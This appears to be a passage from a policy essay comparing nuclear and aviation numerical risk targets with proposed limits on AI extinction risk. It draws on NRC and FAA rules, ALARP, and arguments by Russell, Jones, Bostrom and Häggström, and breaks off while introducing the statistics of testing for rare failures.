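Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two figures for each risk, much as the American advisers proposed in 1980. The upper is the "basic safety level", which the regulator expects any new plant to meet. The lower is the "basic safety objective", below which inspectors need not normally press for further improvements. For the risk that accidents at a site will kill a particular person outside it, the level is 1 in 10,000 a year and the objective is 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, immediately or through later cancers, the level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective is 1 in 10 million a year.

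These figures guide inspectors but are not legally binding, unlike the limits on radiation doses from normal operation. The operator's legal duty is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", meaning until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This duty still applies below the objective, so an operator cannot refuse a cheap and effective improvement on the grounds that the plant has already reached 1 in a million.

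| Country | Harm | Figure, per year | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 0.1% of other accident risk, about 5 in 10 million | Goal in the 1986 policy |
| US | Fatal cancer, people within ten miles | 0.1% of other cancer risk, about 2 in a million | Goal in the 1986 policy |
| US | Core damage, per reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Benchmark for staff |
| US | Large early release, per reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Guideline for staff |
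| UK | Death of a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 (level); 1 in a million (objective) | Guidance for inspectors |
| UK | Accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 (level); 1 in 10 million (objective) | Guidance for inspectors |

The British upper levels are the closest thing in the table to a risk threshold, because a proposed new plant that exceeded them would struggle to get approval. The regulator would still consider the whole safety case, not only the number.

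### Two popular claims

In the United States, the target of less than one reactor meltdown in 10,000 years is a benchmark with no legal force, though people who want similar rules for AI often say that reactor builders must by law prove they meet it. The NRC asks for an estimate rather than a proof, and for many plants even the calculation was voluntary. When it asked operators in 1988 to look for weaknesses that could lead to severe accidents, it did not require probabilistic risk assessment, though most of them chose to use it. According to the NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, companies that obtain a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must carry out an assessment before they load fuel, but the regulation that requires this sets no maximum for the result.

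The second claim is that society accepts a meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the figure Russell gave in one interview. In 1990 the NRC declined to adopt even 1 in 100,000 a year for new designs, although it praised manufacturers for aiming at that. The British figures include 1 in 10 million a year as an objective for accidents that kill at least 100 people, but most meltdowns would kill far fewer. The figure may instead come from manufacturers' own calculations. For the AP1000, a recent design, Westinghouse calculated a core-damage frequency of about 4 in 10 million a year from faults inside the plant, but no regulator required the design to meet that figure.

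Russell's other figure, 1 in a million, has a stronger basis in past regulatory proposals. The staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested it in 1973 as a maximum for serious accidents, defined by the radiation dose to people nearby. The advisory committee proposed the same number in 1976 for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. Neither proposal covered every meltdown, because a containment building may keep the radiation in.

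Premise 1 is therefore true of reactors only in a weak sense. In 1990 the NRC found that the calculated risks at a sample of American plants were lower than the health objectives required, but the plants had received their licences for complying with engineering rules.

### Predicted and observed accidents

By 2026 the world's nuclear power plants had accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time three accidents severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three in 20,000 is about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five in 20,000, or 1 in 4,000. (Smaller fuel melts, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, would raise either figure.)

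Both rates are worse than 1 in 10,000, but three accidents are too few to show that the true rate is. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and there would be three or more about a third of the time. Assuming that accidents are independent and the risk is constant, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,600. The Reactor Safety Study's 1 in 20,000 is near the optimistic end of that range. A rate of 1 in 10 million is far outside it, since the chance of even one such accident would then have been about 0.2%.

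The average accident rate across all the world's reactors is a crude test of any one plant. Chernobyl's reactor had a dangerous design that Western regulators would not have licensed, and operators everywhere have made improvements after each accident. Nobody has reported a severe core-damage accident at a power plant since 2011. But that period covers only about 6,500 reactor-years, and even at a steady rate of 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none would be better than even.

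The causes of these accidents are more informative than their number. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl the operators had disabled safety systems for a test. At Fukushima a tsunami much higher than the designers had allowed for flooded most of the emergency generators, a shared cause like the one in the worked example but on a much larger scale. The tsunami also struck several reactors at once, whereas analysts had usually assessed each reactor by itself. Human decisions and shared causes are the hardest to put into a fault tree. An incomplete list of accidents makes a plant look safer than it is, and the advisory committee warned the NRC in 1987 about "inevitable incompleteness in analysis".

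If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the American benchmark, a core-damage accident would still happen somewhere about every 23 years. Regulators can accept a target at that level partly because core damage need not kill anyone, and partly because they can learn from one accident before the next. Neither reason would apply to the extinction risk that Russell wants to limit.

### The new American rule

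In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April. Congress had asked for rules that would suit any type of reactor, since the older ones were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52 instead, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains.

Part 53 gives risk calculations a larger role but sets no maximum risk. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires an applicant to measure the overall risk to the public and show that it satisfies objectives "acceptable to" the NRC. The applicant can propose both the measure and the objective. Under eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, the applicant must also carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination,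 and update it at least every five years.

Early drafts of the rule included the two health objectives of 1986, which would have given them legal force for the first time. The Commission rejected this in March 2024, but some members of the public still asked for a number. One wanted the health objectives restored because they put human health above efficiency, and another asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. In its replies, the NRC (2026) disagreed with both. It said that the health objectives are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose another. One technical reason it gave for not relying on core-damage frequency was that "core damage" may have no clear meaning in some designs, such as molten-salt reactors. The NRC also held that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

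The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group that supports nuclear power, complains in *Part 53* that this flexibility leaves applicants uncertain because the rule does not define a single, transparent standard of acceptable safety. A commenter on the proposed rule told the NRC that regulators had taken many years to develop the existing measures, so it was unrealistic to expect an applicant to invent one and get it approved within a single application. In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide to acceptable measures and objectives, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. An AI law on the same model would require developers to propose a measure of catastrophic risk and a maximum for it, and a regulator would accept or reject them.

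Patel (2026) reported in July, in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, that the NRC had also proposed changes to the older rules. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would sort possible accidents by how often their initiating events occur, and allow less cautious analysis of the rarer ones. The NRC would put the numerical dividing lines in guidance, so that an applicant could argue for a different approach without an exemption. It chose to sort by initiating events because calculating the frequency of whole accident sequences would typically take a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not require. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October 2026, when the NRC completed a narrower rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order. gHale (2026) describes that rule in *Rule to Streamline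 Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*.

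## What aircraft certification does with numerical targets

American rules come closer to setting a maximum probability for airliners than for reactors. Under section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer must make every catastrophic failure condition "extremely improbable" and ensure that no single failure can cause one. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

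The rule is binding, unlike the NRC's safety goals, but it does not define "extremely improbable" numerically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in guidance, most recently in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which interprets the phrase as a probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply with the rule.

### Where 1 in a billion comes from

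British regulators worked out the figure from standards they had written for Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA's history of the subject. They started from the accident rate of the time, about one severe accident per million flight hours, and estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore reasoned that such hazards should cause a severe accident in a new aircraft less than once in 10 million flight hours.

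To check a design against that total, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Nobody had counted the 100 conditions, and Sassofia (2024), a training firm, describes the number as assumed "arbitrarily" in its summary of the European version of the derivation. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident once every million flight hours, which was the rate from all causes combined in the 1960s. The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 and has kept them.

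The British regulators based their target on the safety record airliners had already achieved, but Russell has no such record for setting his limit on extinction risk.

### A limit on each failure condition

The limit of 1 in a billion applies to each failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has said that regulators certify parts, not the absence of crashes. The FAA warns that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

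A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit can be converted to a year of continuous flight and compared with the reactor figures.

| Harm | Per flight hour | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 114,000 |
| Any of 100 such conditions, each at the limit | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1,140 |
| Reactor core damage, American benchmark | – | 1 in 10,000 |
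| Extinction, Russell's looser limit | – | 1 in 100 million |

The limit for one failure condition is about 11 times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but the total for 100 conditions is about nine times looser. The limit for a single condition is nearly 900 times as high as Russell's limit for extinction. Real airliners spend much of the year on the ground, so their yearly risk would be lower than the table shows.

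Manufacturers compare an estimate with the limit, as reactor operators do. The FAA accepts a calculated figure up to three times the limit as still "on the order of" 1 in a billion, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise. It asks manufacturers to allow for this uncertainty conservatively, but it doesn't require a bound at a stated confidence level.

### The rules that accompany the number

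The FAA does not approve a design on its calculated failure probability alone. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, the agency will not accept a calculated result of "extremely improbable." It also applies several rules that limit how much a calculation can count toward approval.

The single-failure rule is the most important. Engineers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They cannot avoid this by calculating that a part fails once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree simply won't happen, but it forbids using probabilities to judge this. *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the previous version of the FAA's guidance, also says that service experience without the failure "can never be enough". Several failures count as one if the manufacturer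 cannot show that they are independent, so two generators in a room that might flood would break the rule.

Another rule deals with hidden failures. A backup valve, for example, may jam without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft with no backup. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures where practical, or limit how long they can last. If a hidden failure and one other would together be catastrophic, the regulation limits the chance that the hidden one is present to 1 in 1,000. That chance is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks, so a valve that jams once in 100,000 hours on average must be checked every 100 hours. The main valve may then fail no more than once in a million hours, because 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in a million gives 1 in a billion.

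Manufacturers must also justify their assumptions, data and methods. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they should add a safety margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

The FAA leaves some hazards out of the calculation. It does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. Its definition of external events excludes sabotage, much as the NRC's goals do. It also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead.

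### Software has no failure rate

Software is the most important omission for a comparison with AI. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump wears out and fails, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program makes every identical copy go wrong whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise, so a second computer running the same program doesn't protect against it.

In 1988 the FAA explained that its probability methods did not directly apply to software because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing. It referred manufacturers to a separate standard. RTCA, an American standards body, published the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. Engineers first decide how severe the consequences of a software error could be, and this determines the program's development assurance level.

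| Worst consequence | Maximum for the failure condition, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
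| No effect on safety | None | E |

The level determines how much work the developers must do and how much of it someone else must check. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The objectives include writing down what the program should do, tracing each part of the code to one of those requirements, and testing the code.

The tests for level A are especially thorough because testers must show, for every decision in the program, that each condition can change the result by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Testers run the program with both conditions true and then with each one false in turn.

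None of this work produces a probability. Under DO-178C, a software level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not enter one in the safety assessment as they would for hardware. DO-178C does not consider statistical models of software reliability able to give enough confidence at the levels aviation needs. (A later section covers how much testing that would require.) The calculation behind 1 in a billion therefore covers only a modern airliner's hardware, even though the airliner also depends on software that could destroy it.

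Premise 1 is therefore truer of aircraft than of reactors, because aircraft manufacturers must satisfy a binding rule about probability. But AI models are software, and the FAA asks software developers for a careful development process instead of a calculated probability of failure. AI companies that train and test their models without calculating one can point to this precedent, although few could trace a model's behaviour to written requirements, as they would have to under DO-178C.

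### Downer's argument from service history

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that the extreme safety of airliners does not show that the calculations work. He says tests and calculations cannot establish reliability as high as regulators ask for, because engineers can never be sure that the tests resemble real service or that the analysis includes everything that matters. In his view, people know that airliners are reliable because airliners have flown for an enormous number of hours.

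That record is useful for judging a new aircraft only because manufacturers do not start afresh each time. Downer observes that they change their designs slowly, keep what has worked and investigate each accident to correct what has not. Reactors have no comparable record, since there are only a few hundred of them and their designs differ, so regulators must rely on calculations that Downer thinks cannot support such confidence.

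The early history of the Boeing 787 supports him. The aircraft used large lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners, and Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice within ten days in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, which is at least 200 times the predicted rate. Nobody died, and Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

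The FAA has kept the numerical values from the Concorde programme partly because aircraft designed with them, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. The calculations are still useful, because engineers doing them have to look for dangerous combinations of failures before an aircraft flies. Nobody can tell from a service record how many accidents that work has prevented. But if Downer is right, a developer of a new kind of AI couldn't justify the same confidence just by copying aviation's calculations. It would also need a long record of similar systems whose failures people had survived.

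### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was an update of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

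Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, those effects included a shaking control column and several simultaneous warnings.

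The classification determined which requirements applied. The single-failure rule applies to catastrophic conditions, so a "major" condition may depend on a single sensor. It may also occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a condition at the limit for "major" would occur 30 times a year, while one at the limit for "catastrophic" would occur about once in 330 years. Engineers could have calculated the sensor's failure rate perfectly and still have approved the design. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so the software did not malfunction in the usual sense.

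In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already issued instructions to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, followed three months later. The estimated risk was far above what the FAA would have accepted for certification, but the agency trusted pilots to prevent another accident, as Boeing had.

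Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. In its 2024 guidance under that law, the FAA stresses clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. Manufacturers must now check that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. But if the workload is not excessive, they may still assume in their analysis that the pilots' action succeeds.

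### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have begun to consider components that learn from data, such as neural networks that recognise a runway in a camera image. The methods of DO-178C suit these components badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace a network's numerical parameters to written requirements. Test coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests exercise, also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree and a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

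The FAA handles such components case by case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has agreed with Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft electronics, on how to show that a small neural network complies with the rules. The network suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and the conditions it was designed for, along with test results on its accuracy and reliability. For this trial the company chose a level D function, for which the consequences of an error are minor and the FAA requires no calculation of probability. The case therefore doesn't show what the agency would require of a network that could cause a crash.

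The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks applicants for a "conservative estimation" of how often each type of failure will occur whenever the safety assessment has to be quantitative. One suggested method is to take the error rate on the data used to develop the network and add a margin for how much worse the network may perform on new data.

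Suppose a network misjudges the runway's position in 0.1% of the development images, and the analysis shows the rate on new images should be at most 0.1 percentage points higher. The applicant would assume an error rate of 0.2%, or 1 in 500 images. That is far too high for a function whose failure would be serious, so the rest of the system would have to catch nearly all the errors, for example by comparing the network's answer with other instruments. A second network might not help much, because both could fail on the same foggy images. EASA wants applicants to check that supposedly independent components do not make correlated errors. The error rate is also an average, as EASA points out, so a network with a low overall rate may still be dangerous in fog.

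EASA asks for a probability, but acknowledges in the same guidance that connecting probabilities from machine learning with safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more research. For now, it accepts no machine-learning components at software levels A or B, the levels for software whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous consequences.

EASA has kept this caution in its more recent proposals. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It told the trade publication Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that these would initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be and would not allow safety-related systems to continue learning in service. In June 2026 it released further draft guidance covering more kinds of AI, including systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). In a September conference paper presenting its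 approach to Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that applicants should link their evidence to the safety assessment, but it named no maximum failure rate for an AI system.

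## How low an acceptable probability of catastrophe would have to be

Premise 2 is that AI needs a target at least as strict as those for reactors and aircraft. Those targets cover accidents that might kill hundreds or thousands of people, so they would have to be extended to an accident that would kill eight billion. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly set limits by looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, copying a figure from another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. For extinction, these methods give acceptable probabilities ranging from less than 1 in a trillion a year to 97% in a single gamble.

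### Scaling down as deaths rise

Many regulators limit the risk of death for any one member of the public to 1 in a million a year. Everyone would die in an extinction, so each person's risk of dying in one equals the probability that it happens. This rule would therefore allow a 1 in a million chance of extinction every year. But the rule limits only the risk to each person, regardless of how many people would die together.

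For this reason regulators also set limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable levels from 1 in a million a year (British transport of dangerous substances) to 1 in 100 billion (Swiss tunnels and fixed installations). Suppose the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion is eight million times 1,000, so the British figure becomes

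1 in 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = 1 in 8 trillion a year.

The British nuclear regulator's upper figure for accidents that kill 100 people gives the same result. The Swiss figure gives 1 in 800 quadrillion.

Some people consider one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, so they want the limit to fall faster than deaths rise. In 1980 the American reactor advisers proposed a mild version of this, according to the NRC history. They raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, called the risk-aversion coefficient, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. Under this rule, going from 1,000 deaths to eight billion divides the limit by 8,000,000^1.2, or about 190 million, which lowers it to 1 in 190 trillion a year.

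The advisers chose 1.2 for power stations, and nobody knows whether it suits an accident millions of times larger. But Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million is lenient by the standards regulators apply to large accidents. Even proportional scaling, which includes no extra aversion to large accidents, gives a limit 80,000 times stricter.

### Comparison with natural risk

Humanity already faces some risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk had been 1 in 100,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had only about a 5% chance of surviving its roughly 300,000 years, so the true figure is probably lower. Only survivors can make this calculation, which weakens it somewhat. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests a risk of roughly 1 in a million a year. Asteroids account for little of that risk. The one that ended the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, which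 fits Russell's comparison of his limit with the asteroid risk.

Nobody chose the natural risk, so its size doesn't show that people would accept an equal additional risk from a company. A regulator could borrow the NRC's rule that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. For a natural risk of 1 in a million a year, the rule would set a limit of 1 in a billion a year, the strict end of Russell's range.

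*Probing the Improbable* (2008) cites an analysis in which physicists put the risk of catastrophe from particle accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year. Part of the evidence for such estimates is that the Moon has survived cosmic rays with higher energies than any accelerator can reach. AI developers have no comparable natural experiment to draw on.

### Counting expected deaths

Multiplying the yearly probability of extinction by the number of people alive gives the expected deaths per year. For Russell's looser limit,

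1 in 100,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 deaths a year.

The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that a published bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability of an accelerator catastrophe still allowed for 120 expected deaths, with the world's population then at six billion. He thought risk aversion and the value of future lives made a respectable case for a bound many orders of magnitude smaller.

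| Method | Annual limit for extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit for one person's risk | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Russell's looser limit | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 0.1% of natural extinction risk | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| One expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| Scaling in proportion to deaths | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| Scaling with an exponent of 1.2 | 1 in 190 trillion | 0.00004 |

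Eighty deaths a year may sound shocking or trivial. About that many people die worldwide every 40 seconds from all causes, but few governments would license a product that they expected to kill 80 people a year for no benefit. The figure is also an average, and in almost every year nobody would die.

Counting future generations changes the figure enormously. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could yet live on Earth, which turns 80 expected deaths into 100 million. Häggström, a mathematician, gives such sums serious weight but doesn't treat them as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. With some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people in other galaxies, even a probability of 1 in 10^30 would mean trillions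 of expected lives lost, and even crossing a street would count as too dangerous.

### As low as reasonably practicable

None of these calculations includes the cost of making AI safer. British safety law does take cost into account, by requiring reactor operators and other employers to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, traces the rule to a 1949 court judgment against the National Coal Board. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two examples. An employer need not spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, because the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would be proportionate.

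The rule gives no fixed number because the acceptable level of risk depends on which measures exist and what they cost. If someone invents a cheap safeguard, an employer may have to reach a lower risk than the year before. HSE also has no formula for "grossly" and judges it case by case, though its nuclear inspectors have used a rule of thumb that costs can be twice the benefits when the risk to the public is low, and ten times the benefits when it is high.

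In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. A measure that lowers the yearly chance of extinction from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100 million would save an expected 80 lives a year, worth £80 million. If the developer had to spend up to ten times the value of the lives saved, the limit would be £800 million a year, which a large AI company could afford. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9% would save an expected eight million lives a year, and the limit would be £80 trillion a year, close to the output of the world economy.

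If AI is as dangerous as some heads of AI companies have said, the rule would require almost any effective measure, including years of delay. HSE also asks for stricter measures where harm would be irreversible or would fall on future generations, and considers a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risk.

### The case for a higher limit

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that makes living standards grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He says he made up the 1%. People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth as many years' consumption as the growth rate divided by the risk:

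value of a year of life = 10% ÷ 1% = 10.

Jones estimates that a year of life for an average American today is worth about 6 times yearly consumption, or around $250,000 compared with $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

The result depends mostly on how quickly the value rises. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the total risk is about one in three. Jones also tries standard formulas in which the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster and wellbeing has a ceiling. People then stop after 4.5 or 2.4 years, having accepted a total risk of 4% or 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the division gives 5 instead of 10. The value is already 6, so people should never start.

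In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. If wellbeing has a ceiling, people would accept a risk of about 2% to 5% in return for 10% growth, and no more than 7% even for infinite consumption. If AI also halved death rates, they would accept 27% to 29%, because a longer life offsets the chance of an early death. The company heads whom Whitworth listed put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. On Jones's figures, people would accept that risk if AI halved death rates, but not if it only made them richer.

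Bostrom builds his whole argument on longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens humanity to a patient who needs risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

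(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also reports that the cut-off would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life. If people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formula would give about 44% even with the 1,400 years. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, whereas a numerical safety target would let developers launch once they had made AI safe enough.

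In one of Bostrom's examples of delaying launch, the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is after eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved. Reducing the risk to 1 in 100 million at that pace would take about 160 years, by which time everyone alive today would be dead. If research halved the risk every year, it would take 24 years. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today therefore has a strong reason to reject Russell's limit, unless a new method, such as the one Russell hopes for, makes AI safe much faster than gradual improvement could.

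Neither author offers his result as a policy. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction. Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests he has emphasised for most of his career, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Consent and the people who bear the risk

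Häggström's 2025 essay begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two relatives. Most people would refuse. Häggström admits that AI promises far more than five minutes, but the loss would also be far greater, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the people exposed to it, unlike the passenger, have not been asked.

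Both models assume that people share in the benefits. A woman who could never afford the treatments that superintelligence discovers still bears the full risk of extinction. For her, Bostrom's inequality becomes (1 − *x*) × 40 > 40, which no risk above zero satisfies. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose and more to gain. That may be right if the treatments reach them, but they can't ensure that, and they don't decide whether to launch.

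In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also doubts that its arithmetic reflects what people want. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it identifies a gap in Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom infers people's interests from their life expectancy.

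Consent is hard to turn into a rule. Each patient can refuse a medical treatment, but Häggström accepts that no large project would ever go ahead if each of eight billion people could veto a technology, and that any weaker requirement leaves some people exposed to risk against their will. He settles for collective consent, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand, and the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

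People differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit, which he calls his Faust parameter, at 2%, reasoning that advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th release.

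### Which baseline, and who decides

Bostrom's strongest point is that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either. But he counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day, which don't threaten humanity's survival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares AI only with other existential risks, such as engineered pathogens. It concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to all the others combined, and to increase it if not.

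The acceptable AI risk depends heavily on this baseline. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end all other existential risks, which now total 0.1% a year. Another year of waiting then improves humanity's chances only if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile only until that risk falls to about 1%. If the only other danger were the natural risk of 1 in a million a year, waiting would be worthwhile until the AI risk fell to 1 in 100,000. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same trade-off and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

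Using the world without AI as the baseline therefore supports a limit much higher than 1 in 100 million, if superintelligence would remove the other dangers. A baseline that includes competitors' AI is harder to defend. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

Since the acceptable level depends heavily on values, it matters who chooses it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. HSE aims for decisions that reflect society's values, and those values can override a calculation. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres even though the historic risk of death was low, because the public expected a very high standard of care. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* also recommends involving the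 public alongside cost-benefit analysis.

Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risk bounds well before any hazardous experiment, advised by experts with no stake in it. For AI, this would exclude the developers as advisers, because although they know most about the systems, they also stand to profit from them. Even with independent advice, a government that licensed a superintelligent AI would be accepting a risk on behalf of every other country, and most of the people exposed could not vote that government out. Reactor regulators seldom face this problem on the same scale.

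## What testing can show about rare failures

Premise 3 is that empirical alignment cannot show that an AI system meets a strict numerical target. The argument is clearest for testing, because simple statistics limit how much a run of successful tests can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true chance of failing in each one. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. An engineer who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of *p* at which the run would happen only 5% of the time:

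(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

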